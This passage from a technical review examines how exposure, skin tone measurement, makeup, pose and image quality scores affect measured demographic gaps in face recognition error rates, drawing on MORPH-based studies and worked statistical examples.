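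Automatic camera adjustments add a further complication. Borek, Limbocker and Monk (2026) note in *Toward Fair and Accurate Camera Testing* that modern cameras commonly set exposure and white balance automatically based on faces. If a camera brightens dark faces and darkens light ones, its pictures understate real differences in skin tone. Colour errors are common even in standard test data. Vemury and Sirotin found that only about 60% of the images in one NIST mugshot set showed facial colours within the range they had measured on real people.

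Some researchers try to correct skin tone labels using the image's pixels. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) uses software to estimate a Monk skin tone for each person, but the estimate can conflict with how that person looks in a given picture, for example when a light-skinned person is in shadow. In those cases, the study uses the individual typology angle, arctan((L* − 50)/b*), where L* is lightness and b* is the yellow-blue coordinate, measured on the lit side of the face. The angle describes the picture fairly well but is a poor measure of the person's skin tone, because L* depends on exposure.

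An analyst studying how a network handles dark-looking images can use the brightness of facial skin in the picture, whatever caused it. Studying whether a camera captures dark skin poorly requires separate measurements of skin tone and lighting. The analyst can get the lighting from a light meter, the camera's settings or a grey background, and the skin tone from a colorimeter. Neither Howard and colleagues nor Busch and colleagues cleaned the skin before using the colorimeter, so makeup will have changed some of their readings.

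### What wrong labels do to an adjustment

Suppose a matcher's FNMR is 1% in good light and 5% in dim light for both group A and group B. If 90% of group A's mated pairs and 50% of group B's are in good light, the crude rates are 1.4% and 3.0%, and lighting explains all of the gap. Now suppose that 20% of the lighting labels are wrong, at random.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good light | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
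| Truly dim light | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Labelled good | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.7 points |
| Labelled dim | 2.2% | 4.2% | 2.0 points |

A lighting label can mean something different in each group even when its error rate is the same in both. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 pairs, with 20% of the labels wrong. If group A has 900 well-lit pairs and 100 dim ones, 180 well-lit pairs and 80 dim ones are labelled "dim", so more than two thirds of the pairs with that label are well lit and easy. If group B has 500 of each, 100 well-lit pairs and 400 dim ones are labelled "dim", so only a fifth are easy.

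Standardising both groups to A's mix of labels would reduce the gap from 1.6 points to 1.0. The analyst would report that lighting explains little more than a third of the gap and might attribute the rest to the network.

Labelling errors that are more common in one group can reverse the result. Suppose all labels are correct, except that software labels 20% of group B's well-lit pictures as dim because it misclassifies dark skin as poor lighting. B's FNMR in "dim" light is then 4.3%, against 5.0% for A, and the matcher appears to favour B.

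Checking the labels on a sample of images makes it possible to correct for labelling errors. If 20% of labels are wrong in each direction, whether or not the match fails, the true share of pairs in good light is (labelled share − 0.2) / 0.6. For group A that gives (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9, which is the correct share. The same correction works for failures. Failures on pairs labelled "good" make up 0.82% of all A's pairs, out of 1.4% in total, so failures in truly good light are (0.82 − 0.2 × 1.4) / 0.6 = 0.9% of all A's pairs. Dividing by the 0.9 share gives the true FNMR of 1%. Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies random noise, so the method needs many failures.

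Howard and colleagues showed the same thing with skin and race. They generated artificial mated scores that depended on age, gender and colorimeter lightness, but not on race, and then used a standard procedure to choose the best model in each of 1,000 resamples of their volunteers. With the colorimeter values, 97.2% of the models included lightness and 16.5% included race, which is about how often this procedure includes any variable with no effect. When lightness was instead measured from uncontrolled photographs, 99.6% of the models included race and only 29.2% included lightness.

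A finding that race still matters "after adjusting for skin tone" is weak evidence when skin tone was measured from ordinary photographs. A finding that race no longer matters after the adjustment is more robust. Sirotin and Vemury found that race was a predictor in very few of their models of commercial systems, even though a noisy measure of skin lightness would have tended to make it a predictor in more of them.

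### Makeup, and the change between two pictures

The simplest measure of makeup is a classifier that labels each face as made up or not. It gives mascara and a full face of foundation the same label, and it probably detects lipstick and eye shadow better than a foundation chosen to look like skin. Human raters can grade the amount, but they can also miss makeup that doesn't show, and they may expect makeup on women and overlook it on men. Their agreement with one another is worth reporting, though raters who agree may all have missed the foundation. Recording what each person had applied, and where, at the time of capture avoids these problems, but hardly any existing collection includes such a record.

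A false non-match is an error in comparing two images, so the relevant unit for studying it is the pair, even when each image is labeled perfectly. If a woman wears the same makeup in both images, it may do little harm and could even raise the score, whereas makeup in only one changes the apparent shape and contrast of her eyes and mouth between them. If she wears makeup in a share p of her images, independently each time, then 2p(1 − p) of her mated pairs have makeup in only one image. A group that wears makeup more often can therefore have fewer such pairs, since the share falls from 50% for a woman who wears it half the time to 18% for one who wears it nine times in ten and zero for one who always does.

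Labelling errors grow when two labels are combined. If 10% of images have the wrong makeup label, 18% of pairs are wrongly labelled as changed or unchanged. If makeup really changed in one pair out of ten, only about a third of the pairs labelled as changed are labelled correctly. A study could then find almost no effect of changing makeup simply because makeup had not changed in most of its "changed" pairs.

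The available evidence is consistent with an effect of changes in appearance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of makeup. Sirotin and Vemury found a weaker gender effect with same-day pictures. Their group had found a similar pattern in an earlier test of one matcher with 11 camera systems, where men had higher mated scores than women only when the two pictures were taken on different days.

Similar makeup might make the two women in a non-mated pair look more alike and so raise the FMR. An analyst therefore needs to distinguish pairs with makeup in both pictures, in one and in neither. The same applies to lighting and pose.

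### Pose, height and eyewear

Software usually estimates head pose from the image as angles of turn, nod and tilt. Height has to come from the person, and it is worth recording because it can show why the pose differs. Across the commercial systems that Sirotin and Vemury tested, taller people tended to have lower mated scores, and so did people far from average height in either direction. They think camera height is probably the cause. Because men are taller on average, a fixed camera could lower their scores regardless of how well the network handles men's faces.

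Glasses also lowered scores. A yes/no record doesn't show how much of the face glasses hide, and thin frames with clear lenses hide much less than sunglasses do. The Open Source Face Image Quality tool (OFIQ), which European border authorities use to check pictures, counts frames, opaque lenses and strong reflections as covering the face, but not clear lenses or beards, according to eu-LISA's *OFIQ Frequently Asked Questions*. It counts tinted lenses only if their colour differs considerably from the skin, so the same sunglasses could count for one wearer and not for another. Beards and fringes need a separate measure of how much of the face is visible.

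### General quality scores

A single quality score would be a convenient replacement for all these covariates. OFIQ, the reference software for the international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5, gives each image an overall score from 0 to 100 that is meant to predict how well the image will match. It also gives separate scores for components such as sharpness, exposure and pose.

Sirotin and Vemury treat quality as a property of the image, not the person. The standards define it more broadly to include a person's own features (character), how faithfully the picture shows them (fidelity) and how useful the picture is for matching (utility). A utility score can therefore fall because of the face itself. Adjusting for the score would then remove part of the group difference the analyst set out to measure.

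Some component scores depend on skin tone. Kabbani and colleagues ran the OFIQ measures on several public datasets and found that darker faces got lower values for average luminance and dynamic range. They found no clear differences by age or gender, and none by skin tone in the overall score. *Demographic Differentials in Face Image Quality* (Dörsch, Merkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brightness and exposure measures would lead to more discarded pictures of people with darker skin, in both real and synthetic images. eu-LISA, the agency that maintains OFIQ, calls the variation in the exposure measures "a known fact" and plans new algorithms for the next version.

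Studies disagree on whether the overall score varies with skin tone. Busch and colleagues found lower and more scattered scores in the darker classes of their studio pictures, whereas Kabbani and colleagues had found no difference. The studio's known lighting and colorimeter labels favour the newer result, but it comes from 80 people at one university. The score also stayed high for badly exposed faces in the same pictures, so it is a poor substitute for a record of the lighting.

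Whether the scores predict failures is also disputed. When a DHS study tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems, the systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ rated as very poor, and filtering by score did not substantially reduce errors (Biometric Update, *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*). *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) describes tests by NIST, DHS and the UN refugee agency with similar results.

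By contrast, *Face Image Quality and Demographic Variability* (Busch, 2026) cites a NIST comparison in which OFIQ predicted low match scores better than any other quality algorithm. Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* reports that OFIQ also outperformed the quality score from the vendor of eu-LISA's matching system. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* raises reservations about the size of the DHS dataset and its choice of systems.

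These results can be reconciled. If a matcher fails on 100 of 10,000 mated pairs, a score that flags 1,000 pairs, including 30 of the failures, does three times better than chance and might beat every competing score. But 970 of the flagged pairs would have matched anyway, and removing all 1,000 lowers the FNMR only from 1% to about 0.8%. This problem gets worse as matchers improve. The individual components are more useful than the overall score for separating demographic effects from image effects, but the brightness components need checking against skin tone first.

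### Which strangers to compare

The choice of non-mated pairs can also change a measured gap more than any covariate. Two strangers of the same sex, race and age usually get a higher similarity score than two strangers who differ in all three. A test that pairs everyone with everyone includes many easy comparisons, so it overstates how well the algorithm tells similar people apart.

Suppose 90% of the people in a dataset belong to group A and 10% to group B. The false match rate is 1 in 10,000 for two members of A, 1 in 1,000 for two members of B, and 1 in a million for a mixed pair. If the test compares each person with everyone else, only about a tenth of the comparisons for a member of B involve another member of B. The measured rates are then about 0.9 in 10,000 for A and 1.0 in 10,000 for B, which hides almost all of the tenfold difference between the within-group rates.

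Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2012) examined this choice in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, using a combination of three leading algorithms from a US government competition. Restricting the non-mated pairs to people of the same race, the same sex or both, which they call yoking, changed the measured accuracy and the threshold needed for an FMR of 1 in 1,000. Changing the balance between majority and minority groups among the strangers also had systematic effects, but these did not follow a general rule that would allow a simple correction. Choosing strangers who resembled the target also affected performance.

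Cavazos and colleagues repeated the comparison with that older combination and three neural networks. They used indoor photographs from the University of Notre Dame of about 380 East Asian and Caucasian people. The subjects reported their own race and fell within a narrow age range, and both groups were photographed under the same conditions. Tightening the pairing rule clearly lowered accuracy for the two older algorithms and lowered it less for the two newer ones.

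With pairs of the same race and sex, all four algorithms needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces to reach the same FMR. A common summary measure, the area under the curve, did not show this difference. It is the chance that a random mated pair scores higher than a random non-mated one. For the two newest networks it exceeded 0.999 in both groups, but differences appeared once the FMR was set below 1 in 1,000, the range in which real systems operate.

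The gap also depended on how hard the pictures were. The dataset has three levels of difficulty, and the newest networks were almost perfect for both groups on the easier two. On the hardest, all three networks did better on Caucasian faces, while the older combination did not. That exception may be an artefact of how the dataset was made. The older combination merges the top three algorithms from a 2006 competition, and the dataset's makers had used those algorithms' scores to sort the pairs by difficulty. The hardest pairs were therefore selected using the scores of the combination's own components, which could even out differences between the groups.

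A study of how well a network separates similar faces should pair people within the same sex, race and age band. An operator who wants to know how often a search will raise a false alarm should compare visitors with the people in the gallery. Pairing within groups does not equalise makeup, hairstyle or lighting, so two strangers photographed in the same dim office may look more alike because of the lighting alone.

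## Comparing images of equal brightness

The simplest way to remove lighting from a comparison between groups is to compare only pictures that are equally bright. An analyst can stratify the pairs by sorting them into brightness bands and comparing the groups within each band, or match them by selecting pairs so that the groups have the same brightness. Like standardisation, both approaches need enough pictures from every group at each brightness compared, a condition called overlap.

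A cruder approach is to discard images that fail a quality check from every group. In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) tried this on MORPH, using software that checks images against passport photo rules. Just over 48% of the African-American images and just over 57% of the Caucasian images passed, and the brightness scores in particular differed between the groups. Keeping only the passing images removed many of the lowest mated scores in both groups, but it did not explain why African-Americans had more false matches and fewer false non-matches at a fixed threshold.

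A pass mark reflects brightness, pose, expression and many other factors, so this result is weak evidence about lighting alone. The filter may also affect each group differently. Kabbani and colleagues found lower luminance values for darker skin, so the pictures of dark-skinned people that pass a luminance cut-off will tend to be unusually bright for their group.

### The brightness of skin in a picture

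Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured brightness directly and sorted pairs by it. They used 127,319 MORPH images of Caucasian and African-American men and women. Software labelled each pixel as skin, nose, lips and so on, and they then averaged the grey level over part of the skin:

FSB = (1/N) · Σ g(h, w)

FSB is face skin brightness, g(h, w) is the grey level of the pixel at row h and column w, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the sum runs over the N pixels in the region. The region excludes the eyes, eyebrows and lips, where mascara, lipstick and the whites of the eyes would change the average. It also excludes the nose, which often has shiny highlights, and all skin below the level of the nose, where men may have beards. Mostly the forehead and upper cheeks remain, so foundation can still affect the measure.

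Mean brightness was 139 for images of African-American men and 144 for African-American women, compared with 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women. Brightness also varied more among the African-American images, with a standard deviation of about 33, versus 25 for the Caucasian images.

These differences come from both skin and lighting, and the lighting in MORPH varies despite its plain grey backgrounds. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes one African-American subject with 150 pictures in the dataset. Automatic ratings put most of these pictures in the three lightest of six skin classes because many were overexposed. After a correction based on the grey background, most fell in classes III to V.

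A Caucasian face and an African-American face that both have a skin brightness of 165 were probably lit or exposed differently. Matching on face skin brightness gives the network equally bright inputs from both groups, but it does not reproduce the effect of photographing everyone under the same light. A comparison at one fixed brightness estimates a controlled direct effect.

### False matches by exposure

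Wu and colleagues divided the brightness distribution of the whole dataset into five bands, from strongly underexposed to strongly overexposed, with cutoffs at the 5th, 15th, 85th and 95th percentiles. They then took non-mated pairs of people of the same race and sex and classified each pair by the bands of both its images.

They tested ArcFace, an openly available neural network matcher, and an unnamed recent commercial matcher. For each, they set a single threshold that gave Caucasian men an FMR of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. The table shows the FMR in percent, with ArcFace first and the commercial matcher second. A dash marks combinations with fewer than a million pairs.

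| Exposure of the two images | Caucasian women | Caucasian men | African-American women | African-American men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strongly under | – | – | 0.5188 / 0.0285 | 0.0462 / 0.0051 |
| Both under | – | – | 0.4872 / 0.0339 | 0.0440 / 0.0046 |
| Both middle | 0.0359 / 0.0528 | 0.0096 / 0.0096 | 0.3273 / 0.0263 | 0.0374 / 0.0034 |
| Both over | 0.0550 / 0.0698 | 0.0121 / 0.0123 | – | 0.0919 / 0.0067 |
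| Both strongly over | 0.1014 / 0.0921 | 0.0255 / 0.0166 | – | – |
| One under, one over | – | 0.0052 / 0.0019 | 0.1362 / 0.0129 | 0.0168 / 0.0016 |

Two badly exposed faces are more likely to match falsely than two well-exposed ones. With ArcFace, strong overexposure of both images multiplies the FMR by 2.7 for Caucasian men and by 2.8 for Caucasian women. Underexposure raises it less, by 49% for African-American women and 18% for African-American men when both images are in the underexposed band. Among African-American men, overexposed pairs have twice the FMR of underexposed pairs.

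The dashes mark where the two groups don't overlap enough in brightness to compare. Caucasian men have only 1,650 pairs in which both images are strongly underexposed, while African-American men have almost 11 million. The published ArcFace false match rate for those 1,650 pairs is 0.06%, six times the overall rate for Caucasian men, but it corresponds to a single false match. This dataset therefore has too few pairs of Caucasian men to compare the two groups in very dark images.

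Wu and colleagues explain the extra false matches by a loss of detail. They measure detail with a brightness information metric (BIM), the average distance of the skin pixels from their own mean:

BIM = Σᵢ |Bᵢ − B̄| · P(Bᵢ)

Bᵢ is a brightness level, P(Bᵢ) is the share of skin pixels at that level, and B̄ is the mean. If half the skin pixels have a level of 150 and half have a level of 210, the mean is 180 and the BIM is 30. Halving the exposure gives levels of about 75 and 105, and the BIM drops to 15. Brightening the original picture by 75 levels would give 225 and 285, but the scale stops at 255, so the higher level is capped there and the BIM again drops to 15. With less contrast to distinguish one face from another, the network produces more similar vectors for different people.

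The measurements fit this account. For African-American women, the BIM falls from 34.5 in the middle band to 24.5 in the darkest, and for Caucasian men it falls from 34.7 to 25.3 in the brightest. Wu and colleagues also show two people whose similarity score rises from 0.005 in well-exposed pictures to 0.339 in underexposed ones. Unlike the band averages, this comparison holds the faces constant, but one pair chosen as an illustration is weak evidence of the size of the effect. The BIM is also an imperfect measure of useful detail, because a hard shadow across half the face would raise it.

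When one image is dark and the other bright, however, non-mated scores fall, which lowers the FMR. Mated scores fall even further, so more people fail to match their own photographs. Both scores probably fall because the feature vectors carry some information about exposure as well as identity, so a difference in exposure increases the distance between two vectors whoever is in the images. An agency that judged its lighting only by false matches could mistake inconsistent exposure for an improvement.

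### What remains at equal exposure

When both images are in the middle band, ArcFace's FMR for African-American women is 34 times that for Caucasian men (about 1 in 300 compared with 1 in 10,000). The FMR for African-American men is 3.9 times that of Caucasian men, and the FMR for Caucasian women is 3.7 times as high.

Judging how much exposure contributed requires the same ratios before stratification. Combining the published rates with the published pair counts, which cover over 99% of all non-mated pairs, gives these FMRs relative to Caucasian men.

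| | ArcFace, all pairs | ArcFace, both middle | Commercial, all pairs | Commercial, both middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian women | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| African-American men | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| African-American women | 33 | 34 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Restricting the comparison to middle-exposed pairs hardly changes any ratio. Underexposure raises the FMR of African-American women, but both images are underexposed in only about 4% of their pairs. In many others, one image is darker than the other, which lowers the rate, and the two effects roughly cancel. Wu and colleagues conclude that part of the demographic variation in accuracy comes from image quality. Their evidence supports this well for particular pairs, but judging by their own figures, differences in exposure band explain almost none of the overall gap in false matches.

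The middle band may be too wide to equalise brightness. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, give its limits as 115.86 and 198.75. African-American faces probably cluster in the lower half of that range and Caucasian faces in the upper half, so much of the brightness difference between the groups may remain within the band.

Wu and colleagues also examined windows only 40 levels wide, for which they report d′ between mated and non-mated scores instead of FMR. Across the whole middle band, d′ is 8.2 for African-American women and 8.9 for Caucasian men, and in the window from 160 to 200 it is 8.4 and 9.2. The gap between the groups does not shrink when the band narrows, so leftover brightness differences are unlikely to explain it.

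The d′ figures are a poor substitute for the missing false match rates. In the middle band, Caucasian women have a d′ of 8.3, nearly the same as African-American women, but the FMR for Caucasian women is only a ninth as high. African-American men have the highest d′ of the four groups, 9.9, but nearly four times the FMR of Caucasian men. Krishnapriya and colleagues identified the reason in 2019. Mated and non-mated scores are both higher for African-Americans, so the two distributions can be far apart while a fixed threshold still produces more false matches.

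The brightness information metric does not explain the remaining gap either. In the middle band, the four groups' averages all lie between 34.5 and 36.0, although their false match rates differ by a factor of up to 34.

The commercial matcher's FMR for African-American men is 65% lower than for Caucasian men, the reverse of the ArcFace result and of most earlier findings. Wu and colleagues decline to speculate about the cause because they know nothing about how the developer trained the matcher. Both matchers processed the same images, so the direction of the gap between the two groups of men must depend partly on the algorithm.

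Wu and Bowyer obtained a similar result with web photographs of celebrities. They selected images by brightness, head pose and two quality scores, and set the threshold on white men. The FMR for Black women was about 31 times that for white men before selection and 30 times after. The ratio fell more for Asian women, from 27 to 16, and for Asian men, from 14 to 10. Because they applied all the filters together, these reductions could come from pose or sharpness as easily as from brightness. They also took race and sex from a classifier, so the group labels contain errors.

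### A target for the camera

Brightness can be worth correcting even if it does not explain the gap. Wu and colleagues found that the BIM and d′ generally peaked in the brightness windows 160–200 and 165–205, and they recommend a target of 160 to 205. In MORPH, 62% of images of Caucasian men and 59% of images of Caucasian women fall within this target range, compared with 24% for African-American men and 28% for African-American women.

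Those shares are strong evidence that the photographers' lighting suited one group better than the other. But an agency would not gain much by hitting the target exactly, because accuracy changes little near the peak. Moving from the window 145–185 to 160–200 raises d′ from 9.15 to 9.20 for Caucasian men and from 8.36 to 8.42 for African-American women. Avoiding the extremes matters more, since d′ for African-American women is only 7.5 when both pictures are strongly underexposed.

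The best brightness range may also differ between groups. For African-American women, d′ keeps rising up to 180–220, the brightest window reported, while for Caucasian men it falls from a peak of 9.20 to 8.97 in that window. The false match rates are consistent with this. When both images of African-American women are overexposed, ArcFace's FMR is 0.30%, slightly lower than in the middle band. That rate is based on about 580,000 pairs and 1,700 false matches, but the pairs come from only about 1,100 pictures, so it is less certain than it would be with that many independent pairs.

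Wu and colleagues advise adjusting the light for each person when the picture is taken, which is practical in a licensing office or a police station. The target is harder to apply to existing pictures. Wu and Bowyer used the wide middle band for their web photographs because the recommended range would have removed too many images.

### Matching pairs of the same person

Exposure could matter more for false non-matches, since differences in lighting lower mated scores. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, studied mated pairs of women in MORPH, excluding men to avoid complications from facial hair. An ArcFace-type network scored 33,470 Caucasian and 82,572 African-American pairs. The mean score was about 0.76 for African-American women and 0.72 for Caucasian women, so the network does worse on Caucasian women by this measure.

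Pangelinan and colleagues compute d′ between the mated scores of the two groups, so zero means that the groups score equally well. Before any matching, it was about 0.52. Wu and colleagues instead compute d′ between mated and non-mated scores, so theirs should be high.

Their first method measures the difference in brightness between the two images of a pair by subtracting the median grey level of the skin in one image from that in the other. For each Caucasian pair they looked for an African-American pair with the same difference, and then kept the pairs with the smallest differences. d′ fell by 24.2% with 10,000 pairs from each group, by 30.4% with 5,000, and by 46.8% with 1,000. In the set of 1,000, the two images of a pair differed by only half a grey level on average.

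The second method uses the shape of the brightness histogram of a picture's skin pixels, which may have one peak, two or several. Pictures with one peak tended to be badly exposed, with Caucasian faces often washed out to nearly white. Pangelinan and colleagues excluded every pair containing such a picture and drew 5,000 of the remaining pairs from each group, which cut d′ by 39.6%. When they also required at least one image in each pair to have several peaks, they had enough pairs to draw 3,000 from each group, and this stricter selection cut d′ by 57.6%.

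The third method compares brightness across the groups. After again excluding pictures with a single peak, it matches a given Caucasian pair with an African-American pair whose two histograms are similar. It measures similarity as intersection over union, the area two histograms share divided by the total area they cover. With 1,000 to 4,000 pairs from each group, d′ fell by 27% to 33%.

| Method | Pairs per group | Change in d′ between groups | Change in mean score, Caucasian women | Change in mean score, African-American women |
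|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small brightness difference | 10,000 | −24.2% | +3.7% | +2.0% |
| Small brightness difference | 1,000 | −46.8% | +4.2% | +1.4% |
| Histograms with several peaks | 3,000 | −57.6% | +4.7% | +1.3% |
| Similar histograms across groups | 4,000 | −32.7% | +3.6% | +1.6% |
| Similar histograms across groups | 1,000 | −30.6% | +5.9% | +3.7% |

Both groups' average scores rose in every case, which is good evidence that evenly exposed pairs match better. But all three methods keep the easier pairs, and the gap between the groups can shrink among easy pairs for reasons unrelated to how the groups differ in lighting. The results therefore don't establish that brightness causes a quarter to a half of the gap.

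Suppose that half of each group's pairs have similar brightness and half do not. Caucasian women average 0.78 on the similar pairs and 0.62 on the others, and African-American women average 0.80 and 0.70. The overall means are 0.70 and 0.75, a gap of 0.05. An analyst who keeps only the similar pairs finds a gap of 0.02 and reports a 60% reduction. But both groups had the same mix of lighting, so differences in lighting between them explain none of the original gap. The gap shrank because the analyst dropped the pairs on which the groups differ more.

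A better test would keep the hard pairs and give both groups the same share of them. Pangelinan and colleagues came close to this, because nearly every Caucasian pair had an African-American counterpart with the same brightness difference. Computing d′ for that full matched set would show how much the groups' different shares of hard pairs contribute, but their results begin with the best 10,000 pairs.

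Pairs of similar brightness may be easy to match for other reasons too. Two mugshots of a person taken at the same station in the same week are likely to share their lighting, but the person's hairstyle, weight and age are also likely to be the same. Choosing pairs of similar brightness may therefore favor pairs taken close together in time. Comparing pairs with the same elapsed time would help to separate the effect of brightness from the effect of time.

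The data give little support for reading the growth of the reduction from 24% to 47% as a dose-response relationship. The average brightness difference was already only 5 grey levels out of 255 in the 10,000 best pairs, and it is hard to see why a network would respond to a further drop to half a level. The mean scores in the supplement by Pangelinan and colleagues suggest another explanation. Between 10,000 pairs and 1,000, the Caucasian mean rose from 0.7468 to 0.7506 while the African-American mean fell from 0.7758 to 0.7712. More than half of the further narrowing came from lower scores for African-American women, which better lighting should not cause.

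Chance could account for much of the reduction. With 1,000 independent pairs in each group, a d′ of 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.045, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%. The real uncertainty is larger because several pairs can come from one person.

Pairs of pictures can have the same brightness difference but different brightness levels. Two Caucasian pictures at 190 and two African-American pictures at 130 both have a difference of zero, so the first method treats them as perfectly matched. The second method also leaves brightness unequal. Among pictures with several peaks, the median grey level was 179 for Caucasian women and 137 for African-American women. That 42-level gap is nearly as large as the 48-level gap in mean brightness that Wu and colleagues found between the two groups of women.

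The 57.6% figure needs extra caution because the researchers first computed d′ for each type of pair and then built their subsets from the types with the smaller gaps. Only about 3,700 Caucasian pairs, 11% of the total, qualified for the subset with the largest reduction. Averaging over ten random draws of 3,000 from those pairs hides the uncertainty, since the draws contain mostly the same pairs.

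Only the third method compares the actual brightness of the two groups' pictures, so its result is the most relevant here. Excluding single-peak pictures without matching across groups reduced d′ by 39.6%, to about 0.31. Exclusion followed by matching reduced it by 32.7%, to about 0.35. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that matching reduced the gap beyond what discarding bad pictures did. The reduction stayed near 30% even when the histograms were matched more closely.

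### Whether darker skin causes false matches

The remaining question is whether dark skin itself raises a network's similarity scores for images of different people. *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race and Skin Tone* (Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues, 2020) uses a within-group design of the kind Sen and Wasow recommend, restricted to the African-American men in MORPH.

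The study compared two sets of non-mated pairs. One came from the high-scoring tail of the distribution, just above the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000, where false matches occur. The other came from the middle, where scores are typical for two different people. If dark skin causes false matches, dark faces should be more common in the tail than in the middle. Three people rated each face on a six-step scale from light to dark, without knowing which set it came from.

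The ratings were almost the same in both sets. Step V was the most common, followed by IV, VI and III, and hardly any faces were rated I or II. The result held for ArcFace and for an older network. The researchers later repeated the comparison with six raters, an automatic measure of skin tone and pictures corrected using their grey backgrounds, and again found no shift towards darker skin in the tail.

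This design resembles a medical case-control study, and its sensitivity depends on the number of cases. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer, 2021) describes samples of 500 pairs from each region, with 982 and 967 different images. Suppose half of the faces in the middle of the distribution are dark. If two dark faces matched falsely twice as often as any other pair, about 60% of the faces in the tail would be dark, and samples of this size should reveal that shift. If they matched falsely only 25% more often, the share would be 53%, and chance and inconsistent ratings could easily hide the difference.

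The study therefore provides good evidence against a large effect of dark skin among African-American men, but little evidence about a small one. Its results are compatible with the 24% higher FMR that Wu and colleagues found for strongly underexposed pairs in the same group. The study also provides little evidence about the contrast between very light and dark skin, since the sample contained almost no light faces. Still, if skin tone were the main reason for the fourfold gap between African-American and Caucasian men, we would expect some gradient between steps III and VI.

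Similarity of skin tone does seem to matter. Krishnapriya and colleagues report in the 2021 paper that pairs with the same skin tone were more common in the high-scoring tail, which fits the lower scores of unequally bright pairs. A group whose members all had nearly the same skin tone, light or dark, could therefore have more false matches. In MORPH, this effect would narrow the observed gap, because brightness varies more among African-American pictures than among Caucasian ones.

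Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023), in *What's color got to do with it?*, converted MORPH images to grey and scored the same pairs again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.97 for ArcFace and 0.96 for a commercial matcher, with no consistent loss or gain for any of the four groups. They suggest that factors beyond skin tone may underlie the demographic differences. The experiment supports this only in part. It rules out hue as an important cause, but it doesn't test lightness, because a dark face is still dark in a grey image.

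## Equalising makeup, hairstyle and visible face

Brightness is unlikely to explain why women have more false matches than men of the same race, because women's and men's skin is almost equally bright in the MORPH mugshots. The sexes differ much more in makeup, hairstyle and how much of the face a picture shows. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that, with current software, women's false match rate on photographs of real people was still 1.7 to 2.7 times men's.

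### How makeup changes scores

Ueda and Koyama (2010) showed viewers photographs of 24 Japanese women and found that lightly made-up faces were easiest to recognise, followed by bare faces and then heavily made-up ones. Light makeup may accentuate a face's distinctive features, while heavy makeup makes the eyes and lips larger and more symmetrical, and so less distinctive.

Antitza Dantcheva, Cunjian Chen and Arun Ross give that explanation in *Makeup challenges automated face recognition systems* (SPIE Newsroom, 2013), where they also describe their own 2012 test of face recognition software. They took four images each of 99 women from YouTube makeup tutorials, two before makeup and two after. Four matchers then compared pairs of images in which both faces, neither face or only one face had makeup. Scores fell when only one did. For the commercial matcher, the equal error rate (the error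 rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are the same) was substantially higher for these mixed pairs than for either other type of pair. Eye makeup had the largest effect.

Because each tutorial shows the same woman before and after, ageing and weight cannot explain the drop. Hair can explain a little of it, since a few women's hairstyles change drastically between the two stages, according to West Virginia University's *Makeup Dataset*. The two "before" images were probably also taken closer together in time than a "before" and an "after" image, which would make the unmixed pairs easier to match. A tutorial is also likely to show a bigger change than most travellers make between their passport photo and a face check at the airport.

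Three of the four matchers compared local texture, which makeup alters directly, and all four are much older than today's networks. But makeup is still recognised as a difficulty. Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch, in *Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition*, list cosmetics among the changes that can lower accuracy, and *The Effect of Disguise and Makeup in Facial Recognition* (2025) does the same for recent methods. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework* (2025) found that photo filters that warp the shape of a face harm recognition most, while those that change only its colours harm it less. If real makeup works the same way, contouring and redrawn eyebrows should affect recognition more than foundation.

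All 99 people in the tutorials were women. The experiment is good evidence that changing makeup lowers mated scores, but it does not estimate how much makeup contributes to the gap between women and men.

### Testing the suspected causes one at a time

*Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) looked for that contribution using ArcFace and four sets of photographs: the African-American and Caucasian parts of MORPH, indoor portraits from the University of Notre Dame, and pictures of Asian faces from the web. In the first three sets, women had an FMR of about 1 in 10,000 at the threshold that gave men an FMR of 1 in 100,000.

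They then took one condition at a time, kept only the pictures that met it, and recalculated d′ between mated and non-mated scores for each sex. The table shows men's d′ minus women's, so a smaller number means a smaller gap.

| Pictures kept | MORPH African-American | MORPH Caucasian | Notre Dame | Asian web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.62 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Neutral expression | 1.53 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
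| Head within 5 degrees of level | 1.73 | 1.29 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Forehead clear of hair and hats | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.46 | – |
| Women without makeup | – | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Albiero and colleagues describe all of these as negative results, because women's mated and non-mated scores stayed closer together than men's under every filter. That standard is demanding, since a factor fails it unless it explains the whole gap. Removing makeup narrowed the gap more than any other filter did, by 37% for Caucasians in MORPH and by 22% and 23% in the other two sets. Pose explains almost none of the gap in these pictures, which counts against the idea that cameras set for men's height cause it.

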